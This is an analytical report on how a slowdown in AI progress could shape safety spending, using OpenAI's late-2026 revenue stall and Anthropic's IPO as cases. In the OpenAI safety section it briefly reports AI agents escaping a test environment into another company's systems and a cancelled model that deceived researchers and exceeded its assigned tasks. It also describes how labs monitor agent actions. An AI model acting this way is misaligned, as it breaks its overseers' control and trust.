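# What a plateau in AI capabilities would do to safety investment and lab incentives

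## What a plateau is and how it could affect safety work

A plateau in AI capabilities is a period of a year or more in which the best AI models improve much more slowly than before at every frontier lab, the industry's term for the companies that build them. The best-known frontier labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each trains general-purpose models that write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The labs also spend money, staff time and computing power (compute) on safety. They test models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave as intended and monitor them in use. Charities and governments fund similar work outside the labs. Safety investment is the total of all this spending.

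AI safety work has developed in an industry that expects its models to keep improving quickly. Investors value the labs on that expectation, the labs order data centres years ahead because of it, and much of the public worry about AI rests on it. No plateau is under way as of December 2026. A plateau would disrupt all of this at once, and it is unclear whether safety work would gain or lose.

### Plateau, stall, bust and pause

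People use the word "slowdown" for several different events, which leave the labs with very different amounts of money. A plateau is a large drop in the pace at which AI models improve, even if progress doesn't stop completely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases among four scenarios for 2030 developed jointly with the OECD. In "Progress stalls", capabilities stay largely unchanged, much as passenger aircraft got faster quickly between 1930 and 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limits. In "Progress slows", gains continue but come harder, as they did in antibiotic discovery after its golden era of the 1940s to 1960s. Both scenarios count as plateaus under this definition.

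A commercial stall occurs when a lab's revenue stops growing, whether or not its models are still improving. OpenAI in late 2026 is the example, with flat revenue and better models. An investment bust is a sharp fall in the value of AI companies and in the money available to them. The telecom industry had a similar bust in 2001, when investors stopped funding new fibre-optic networks although the technology still worked and was improving.

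A pause is a slowdown that labs or governments choose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate on slowing down. Days later, the company published three measurements that other labs could copy, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). One tracks how a lab divides up its compute, which Anthropic described as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Unlike a plateau, a pause needs that kind of checking because each lab would gain by cheating.

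A pause also lets someone decide where the freed resources go. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a version called pacing. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab crossed a threshold, incentives would push its compute and talent towards spreading existing AI through the economy, or towards research that makes further automation safer. In a plateau, no one directs this shift. Compute that is no longer worth using for training goes wherever managers, customers and creditors send it, and safety work has to compete for it.

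These events can also cause one another. Most people think of disappointing models scaring off investors, but Bengio and colleagues describe how a lack of returns could lead companies to invest less and so slow the models. When they wrote in February 2026, training a frontier model cost about $500 million in compute alone, and they estimated that the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The compute used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year, a rate that would multiply it some 3,000 times in five years. Bengio and colleagues call these investments a bet on uncertain returns. If the revenue doesn't appear, companies may sharply cut their spending on scale. Compute would then grow more slowly, and further gains would have to come mainly from better algorithms. The OECD scenarios include both directions. A significant drop in investment is one possible cause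 of "Progress stalls", while in "Progress slows" investors who see lower returns make it harder to keep scaling, which slows the models further.

The effect of a plateau on safety work depends a good deal on whether the technique stops producing gains before the money runs out. If it does, the labs enter the plateau with cash and a great many chips, but if the money runs out first, they enter it poor. A chart of model capabilities could look the same in both cases.

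### Where progress stands in December 2026

The usual evidence on the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

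A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes several times faster. A model with that horizon may still fail at some two-hour tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human testers start without prior context, like a new hire.

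In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Nine months earlier, Bengio and colleagues reported a doubling time of seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year, so growth has recently sped up. If the doubling time lengthened to two years, horizons would grow by about 40% a year, which would clearly be a plateau on this measure.

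In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring because spotting a plateau depends on the doubling time, though one possible bias, from stronger human testers doing the harder tasks, remains unchecked.

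A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. METR's own results on work that calls for judgment raise the same doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Even so, the newest models had improved on that task from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. These findings show slower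 progress on messier work, not a plateau. But if customers mainly want that work done, a lab's revenue could stall while the headline chart keeps climbing.

Evidence from inside a lab also counts against a plateau. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully verify these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

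Some observers expected a slowdown by about now. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the pace at tenfold a year and predicted that it would drop in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. A lab can multiply its spending on a method very fast while that spending is small, but once it is large, it can grow only about as fast as the lab's total compute. As of November the pace was still tenfold, with a year left in the forecast period.

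This definition is hard to apply. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can settle whether AI is "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI. Scores on any single test can flatten because the test has run out of hard questions. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it then had, and it has since added longer ones. Whether AI is improving "much more slowly than before" is therefore a judgment, and it is safer to make when several different kinds of measures flatten together.

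### What safety investment consists of, and how much there is

Safety investment takes four forms. Labs employ researchers who study how to make models honest and controllable, and how to detect when they are not. Labs also run safeguards alongside their models, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests and monitors that check what an AI agent is about to do. These safeguards use compute whenever the model runs, so their cost rises with use rather than with the research budget. Outside the labs, independent researchers and evaluators such as METR study and test models. Governments maintain bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

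IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released in September, describes a monitor that checks the actions of the company's AI agents before they take effect. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human. Machines do nearly all of this work, so a lab could save compute by checking less.

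Estimates of the amount of safety work exist mainly for the labs, and each measures something different. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke counted 59posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each lab. The share of publications about safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for safety.

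The count has considerable weaknesses. Finke concedes several, above all that it treats a blog post and a paper as equal. Readers of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found more. The count had missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which may explain part of the fall. DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which dilutes its safety share. The most serious objection is that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models better. If they publish safety findings more freely, safety's share of publications is a poor guide to its share of the work. A lab that became more secretive about capabilities during a plateau would then appear to be shifting toward safety even if no researchers had moved.

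Headcount is a more direct measure of safety work. The March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) said that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson calls this a rough estimate, and any such count depends on whether it includes people such as engineers who make models more reliable. Headcount is also becoming a less useful measure as AI does more of the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

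Compute may be the better yardstick for that reason, and one lab has measured it, though the figures cover only one week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that safety took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) also gives this figure. IT之家 puts the safety share at about 12% within the research that AI itself carries out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute for safety classifiers. Safety research also needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of staff can be larger than its share of compute.

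These numbers don't measure money, and they don't cover grants or government budgets. They do suggest that safety is a small part of what the labs do. So in a plateau, a lab short of cash would save little by cutting safety research, and a lab with idle chips could multiply that research at little expense.

### Five channels

A plateau could affect safety work through five channels. The first is lab finances, meaning what a lab earns, raises and owes. The second is capital expenditure (capex) commitments, the spending on data centres and chips that labs and their suppliers have promised for years ahead, often under contracts that require a lab to pay for compute even if it doesn't use it. The third is competition, the pressure from rivals' releases and prices. The fourth is safety budgets, the money that labs and donors set aside for safety. The fifth is policy attention, the interest that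 officials, legislators and voters take in AI. For each channel, there are reasonable arguments that a plateau would help safety work and that it would hurt it.

| Channel | How a plateau could help safety | How it could harm safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lab finances | A model that stays competitive for longer has more time to earn back its cost, which leaves a lab with money to spare. | A lab that can no longer promise growth loses its investors, and near failure it may take gambles whose losses fall mostly on others (risk-shifting). |
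| Capex commitments | Chips that giant training runs no longer need become cheap for safety experiments and monitoring. | Fixed bills squeeze every other budget, and idle chips form a compute overhang that lets capabilities jump once a new method arrives. |
| Competition | With no breakthrough to reach first, a lab loses less by holding a model back for more tests. | Labs with near-identical models fight over price and speed, and each safeguard is a cost that a rival can skip. |
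| Safety budgets | When capability research yields less, talent and compute move to reliability and safety. | Safety research brings in little revenue, so managers who need savings cut it early. |
| Policy attention | Legislators and standard-setters get time to understand the models they are regulating. | Voters and officials lose interest in a technology that has stopped surprising them, and laws and public funding stall. |

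A plateau could affect some of the four forms of safety investment more than others. Research inside labs depends most on finances and budgets. Safeguards that run with the model depend on the price of compute and on what rivals charge, so a price war could lead labs to cut them without cutting research staff. Government bodies depend on policy attention. Outside researchers need donors and access, and METR's experience with redactions shows that a lab protecting trade secrets can limit what they publish even when it gives them access.

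The direct evidence on competition comes from a period of fast progress. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had been the core of its safety effort. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described it as a promise to stop building models if their capabilities outran the company's ability to control them. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* reports that Anthropic then weakened that commitment to keep up with other labs. This suggests that racing wears down safety commitments. A plateau might relieve the pressure, but only if rivalry fades when progress does, and rivals with equal products often compete harder. In a letter covered by EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's good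 example may have little effect on labs with which it lacks trust, communication and shared standards. A plateau would give the labs time to build these, but no particular reason to do so.

Policy attention has recently risen as AI progress has seemed to speed up. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, put the post's views at 159 million. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, trace the surge in public concern to this resignation, which Coxon attributed to the risk of human extinction, and to chief executives' later calls for a slowdown. If alarm about fast progress brings attention, a plateau could well reduce it, though a few weeks of headlines cannot show that a plateau would have the opposite effect. But a plateau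 would also ease what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for proof leave people exposed. Research on risks could catch up with the models, though governments might no longer want to act on the results.

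## OpenAI in late 2026: flat revenue and fixed computing bills

Late in 2026, OpenAI's revenue stopped growing while its compute bills kept rising, a problem that a plateau in AI capabilities could bring to every frontier lab. This commercial stall happened without a plateau, so it doesn't directly show what a plateau would do to safety work. It is still useful to study because leaks have made OpenAI's finances unusually visible for a private company, and because OpenAI made several large decisions about safety in the same half-year.

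### The shortfall

In early December The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI had ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected (relayed in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). That implies an internal target of a little over $60 billion. The change was abrupt, since revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). In October the press was still reporting that OpenAI expected $70 billion or more by the end of the year, according to a Chinese business report (虎嗅网, 2026, *OpenAI被困在增长里*).

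Annualized revenue is an informal figure, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Landymore describes a mix of income from current subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use the products over a year. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, judging by 虎嗅网's comparison with Anthropic, which comes to $40 billion a year, but its annualized figure was already $50 billion by the end of that quarter. Both can be right if sales rose during the quarter. The annualized figure for advertising is more doubtful. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reported a rise from $2 billion to $3 billion in under a month, but the higher number scales up revenue from Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. Two flat months in such a figure are weaker evidence than two flat quarters in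 audited accounts would be.

Spending also went over plan. OpenAI now expects to pay out $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. According to 虎嗅网, this cash burn is $20 billion above the earlier forecast, while the revenue forecast rose by only about $5 billion. For 2027, OpenAI forecasts a cash burn of $40 billion and revenue of $105 billion, three times this year's revenue. A source familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet.

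Raising more money has been slow. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Too few signed up, so it lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. By 6 November it had raised about $11 billion and had to extend the deadline.

In response to the reports, OpenAI told Forlini that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business", that advertising was growing fast, and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. It also pointed to its cybersecurity products. The doubling came before the flat months of October and November, so it is not evidence about revenue in those months.

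Investors reacted on Friday 4 December, when the S&P 500 closed down 1.16% and the Nasdaq 100 down 2.37%, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026). The chip companies AMD and Arm lost more than 9%, and Oracle, which is building data centres for OpenAI, lost more than 7%. Nvidia fell by about 8%, and CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity for AI, by 12%. OpenAI's revenue was only one of the causes. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also cites a report that Nvidia might file its quarterly accounts late, and Nvidia's chief executive had appeared before a Senate committee the day before. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, but they should have fallen too if investors had decided that demand for AI in general was fading. Investors seem to have sold shares in the companies that depend on OpenAI's ability to pay, though one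 day's trading is weak evidence for any explanation.

### Better models, flat sales

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, was a clear advance on some measures. It was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The best models scored under 1% in March, when ARC Prize launched the test with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*.

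Customers were less impressed. One well-known developer who tested GPT-6.2 Astra early wrote that he "genuinely hated" parts of it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded on the day of release that the company had much to do to make the model easier to work with. 虎嗅网 reports that it did no better on an independent test of coding agents than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and trailed Anthropic's latest model. Business customers pay heavily for coding. In the week to 3 December, GPT-6.2 Astra took 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its release.

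The standstill supports the worry that a lab's revenue can stall while headline scores keep climbing. But a two-month standstill on one skill at one lab is far from a plateau.

The reception of GPT-6.2 can explain only part of the stall, though the press mostly blamed it. Revenue had been flat since the end of September, and the model was on sale for only the last two weeks of the period. Rivals had released strong, cheaper models in the meantime. OpenAI had also cancelled its planned October model after safety tests.

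A shortage of compute may also have held back sales. In September, OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for ChatGPT Pro, its $200 tier, to preserve capacity for existing ones, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was already short of chips when the stall began, and nobody has reported that the stall left any idle for safety researchers to use.

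### How long the money lasts

If OpenAI burns $45 billion a year, its $130 billion will last just under three years, until about the autumn of 2029. This assumes that OpenAI can spend everything on its balance sheet, that it raises nothing more and that the burn stays the same. The last assumption is doubtful, because OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. To reach $45 billion for the year, it must burn about $41 billion in the other three quarters, a pace of $55 billion a year.

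OpenAI's own longer forecast supports this. In a presentation prepared in July for a computing deal, the company projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to the end of 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, citing the Financial Times). Subtracting this year's $45 billion leaves $233 billion over four years, or about $58 billion a year. The money in hand would cover a little over half of the $233 billion, so OpenAI would have to find roughly $100 billion more.

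All of these forecasts assume very fast revenue growth. In the July presentation, revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030, about ten times this year's figure. Suppose revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027 while costs stayed as planned. OpenAI would miss its revenue forecast by $55 billion and burn $95 billion instead of $40 billion. This somewhat overstates the burn, because a company with fewer sales also spends less on serving customers.

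| Annual burn | Where the figure comes from | How long $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | OpenAI's forecast for 2027 | 3 years 3 months |
| $45 billion | OpenAI's forecast for 2026 | 2 years 11 months |
| $55 billion | Average pace over the last three quarters of 2026 | 2 years 4 months |
| $58 billion | Average for 2027 to 2030, from the July projection | 2 years 3 months |
| $95 billion | Revenue stuck at $50 billion in 2027, costs as planned | 1 year 4 months |

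OpenAI is not close to running out of money in any of these cases, but it cannot carry out its plans without new investors. Their willingness to invest depends on growth, which stopped in October.

### The bills for compute

News reports put OpenAI's compute spending at about $750 billion through 2030. This figure is a forecast, not a total of signed contracts, although people often call it a commitment. OpenAI raised it from $600 billion in July, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足”*, trace it to The Wall Street Journal in July and The New York Times in September. Stan describes a July presentation with a higher figure, $856 billion, under a heading that also includes infrastructure, but cautions that the two headings may not cover the same things.

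Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, $750 billion comes to $150 billion a year, or three times OpenAI's present annualized revenue. Most of that spending must come later in the period, when OpenAI hopes to be much bigger, because its revenue and cash burn this year total only about $80 billion, which has to cover staff and all other costs too. A bill of $150 billion would take less than half of OpenAI's 2030 revenue if that revenue reached $350 billion, but if revenue stayed where it is, no plausible amount of fundraising would cover the difference for long.

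The signed contracts are nearly as large as the forecast. 虎嗅网 values the Oracle contract at about $300 billion, and 鲍 and 张 give $250 billion for Microsoft and $138 billion for Amazon. These total $688 billion, but not all of it falls due by 2030. The Amazon agreement runs for eight years, and OpenAI has not disclosed a timetable for the Microsoft spending. Much of the Oracle capacity was still in development in September, and a company can often renegotiate a contract for capacity that hasn't been built. The bills may therefore be less fixed than the totals suggest, but outsiders mostly cannot see the terms that determine by how much.

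Other companies have taken on part of the risk. Nvidia agreed in August to back the first phase of an Ohio data centre project for OpenAI with up to $105 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Oracle has borrowed heavily to build what it promised OpenAI, and on 4 December the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record. Stan points out that this kind of financing allowed OpenAI to raise its compute forecast in July while lowering its cash burn forecast from about $305 billion to $278 billion. If OpenAI could not pay, its suppliers and their lenders would bear much of the loss.

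### How distress changes what a firm does

Economists have three well-known accounts of why a firm that may not be able to pay its debts behaves differently from a healthy one.

The first is debt overhang, which Stewart Myers set out in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Shareholders of a firm with no debt will fund any project worth at least what it costs. But suppose the firm has no other assets and owes creditors a payment due after it invests. The creditors collect first, so shareholders will fund a project only if it is worth at least its cost plus the debt. If the project costs $10 million and is worth $15 million, and the firm owes $8 million, shareholders would put in $10 million and get back $7 million. They therefore refuse, and the $5 million of value the project would have created is lost. Safety research is vulnerable to this because it costs money now and brings benefits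 late, often by preventing trouble that a failing firm doesn't expect to be around for.

Risk-shifting works differently, since the firm spends its money but on the wrong things. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described it in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), using a choice between two investments with the same average return, one much riskier than the other. Once a firm has borrowed, its owners gain by taking the riskier one, because they keep any winnings above what the firm owes while the lenders absorb most of the losses. The owners may even prefer a gamble that is worse on average. Suppose a firm has $80 million and owes $100 million. If it takes no risk, the creditors get $80 million and the shareholders get nothing. If it puts everything into a project with a 40% chance of returning $160 million and a 60% chance of returning zero, the average return is only $64 million, but the shareholders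 have a 40% chance of $60 million, worth $24 million to them. The creditors' expected share drops from $80 million to $40 million. Jensen and Meckling add that lenders expect this, so they charge more or write restrictions into the loan.

Both of these accounts concern losses to people who chose to do business with the firm, while Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is about harm to everyone else. A firm that injures people can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as its assets shrink. Suppose that a lab's product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and that a $3 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected harm is $10 million, so a lab that could pay the full damages would take the precaution. A lab with only $20 million left would expect to lose just $200,000 from the accident, so it would save money by skipping the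 precaution. Economists have since looked for these effects in the safety records of airlines, factories and nuclear plants.

### How far the theory fits OpenAI

OpenAI has raised most of its money by selling shares. *Scaling AI for everyone* (OpenAI, February 2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. Shareholders are not owed fixed payments, and they bear the loss if the company makes a bad bet. Debt overhang and risk-shifting at the expense of lenders would not arise in a lab that had shareholders and no debts of any kind.

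The compute contracts complicate this because, where OpenAI must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it, the supplier is in much the same position as a lender, with a fixed claim that comes ahead of the shareholders. Some suppliers, including Amazon and Nvidia, are also shareholders, and they would gain little from a gamble that enriched them as owners but cost them as creditors. Oracle and the banks behind it have more reason to worry about such a gamble.

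With OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion, its shareholders appear for now to have more to lose from its failure than its suppliers do, and no reason to gamble with the company. But that valuation can shrink quickly. Myers distinguished a firm's existing assets from its growth opportunities, which have value only if the firm keeps investing in them, and argued that firms made up mostly of growth opportunities should borrow less. OpenAI is an extreme example, since nearly all of its valuation rests on growth. When it lowered its asking price this autumn, it gave up $150 billion of paper value, more than the total assets on its balance sheet.

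The half-filled funding round looks a little like debt overhang, because new investors may suspect their money will go toward old bills. A simpler explanation is that they thought the price was too high and had somewhere else to invest. Anthropic had just gone public, and one investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from the listing.

Shavell's problem applies to a lab however it raises its money, even if it is not in financial distress. The accidents that most worry safety researchers could do more than $1.25 trillion of damage, so even a thriving lab would not bear their full cost. The problem gets worse as a lab's valuation falls, because shareholders have less to lose. It is the only one of the three mechanisms that already operates at OpenAI. The other two would become serious if the valuation collapsed while the contracts stayed in force,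 which is roughly what would happen in an investment bust.

A solvent lab can also face pressure for quick revenue. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027. According to 虎嗅网, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo in early December that until then the main measure of the business would be "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money that arrives sooner, instead of the number of users. 虎嗅网's account of the memo doesn't mention safety, but taken literally, the new measure favours a product that can ship this quarter over research that might prevent an accident in two years.

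### Safety decisions in the same months

OpenAI's first big safety decision in this period was a reorganization in July. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. Such a merger can bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, or leave them with a boss who is also responsible for getting models finished. Nothing published so far shows which has happened at OpenAI. The shortfall cannot be the reason for the reorganization, since revenue was growing faster in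 July than at any time since.

Later in July OpenAI began to slow its training. Its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in early August an unreleased model, Astra, showed signs of dangerous skill at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this extra compute, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute to a safety team.

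This is a large expense for safety work. If monitoring adds 20 units of compute to every 100, dropping it would free a sixth of the total. By comparison, Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research compute excluded its safety classifiers. Reducing monitoring would save a lab much more than dismissing researchers, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety during the slowdown. OpenAI's own data on its chips are less encouraging. In the week after it restricted Astra, the model's share of chips fell by 59%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The data break compute down by model and not by purpose, so some of the compute that moved to other models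 may have gone to safety experiments. OpenAI did give safety and alignment work priority in moving to its new, more secure systems. Still, OpenAI put most of the freed compute to other uses within days, so safety researchers would not necessarily inherit the chips in a plateau.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. It was the first model the company had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, Fortune (2026) reported. By the end of the month, OpenAI had cancelled the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The company had expected it to be a major improvement, above all at working without human help. But in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relied on The Wall Street Journal.

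The cancellation is the strongest evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up revenue for safety, and it may have given up a good deal. It left the company without a new flagship model in October and the first half of November, when its revenue stopped growing. Nobody has measured how much revenue the missing model would have brought in. The upper limit is the whole gap between OpenAI's revenue and its target, about $12 billion a year or $1 billion a month, but the true figure is probably well below that, given how strong the competition was. In a post at the end of November, Altman and Brockman wrote that pausing the training and evaluation of their best models had carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. They argued for rules that would also bind rival labs.

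So safety decisions may have affected revenue, at least at first, rather than the reverse. The reorganization, the training pause and the cancellation all came before the flat months or just as they began, so none of them can be a response to the shortfall. OpenAI's next decisions are the ones that matter for the question of a plateau, now that the company knows roughly what a cancelled model costs and needs to impress investors before it goes public.

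There is little evidence yet on whether the shortfall has affected safety spending. The accounts of OpenAI's finances by Forlini, Landymore and 虎嗅网 mention no cut to safety staff, testing or monitoring, and none of the reporting on its safety decisions attributes any of them to the shortfall. On 18 November, after about seven weeks of flat revenue, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed alignment, sandboxing and monitoring among the company's safeguards, from training through to release, but it describes policy and gives no spending figures. Two months is also a short time for cuts to appear, since companies usually set budgets once a year and OpenAI still has enough money for two or three years at close to its present burn rate. It does not publish what it spends on safety, so a modest cut in 2027 could go unnoticed unless former staff disclosed it.

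## Anthropic's share offering: long commitments and customers free to leave

Anthropic's finances are easier to study than OpenAI's because Anthropic now sells its shares to the public. US law requires companies that do this to publish a prospectus with their accounts, main contracts and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it in November.

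Anthropic's shares sold for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) put its size at 1.127 billion shares, which comes to $93.5 billion. Some of that may have gone to existing shareholders, who could also sell in the offering. Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*.

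Anthropic has not had a commercial stall like OpenAI's, but its prospectus shows how much even a thriving lab depends on further growth.

### What customers have promised and what Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times what it was a year earlier. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of it came from businesses that pay by usage. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and about four times as much, $9.7 billion, on compute and infrastructure for research and development.

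The company made an operating loss of $693 million in that half-year. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but nearly all of that was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and the value of the notes it owed rose as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

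Revenue growth then slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That price difference helps explain why a lab signs contracts for a decade or more, which are the cheaper way to buy compute as long as demand keeps growing.

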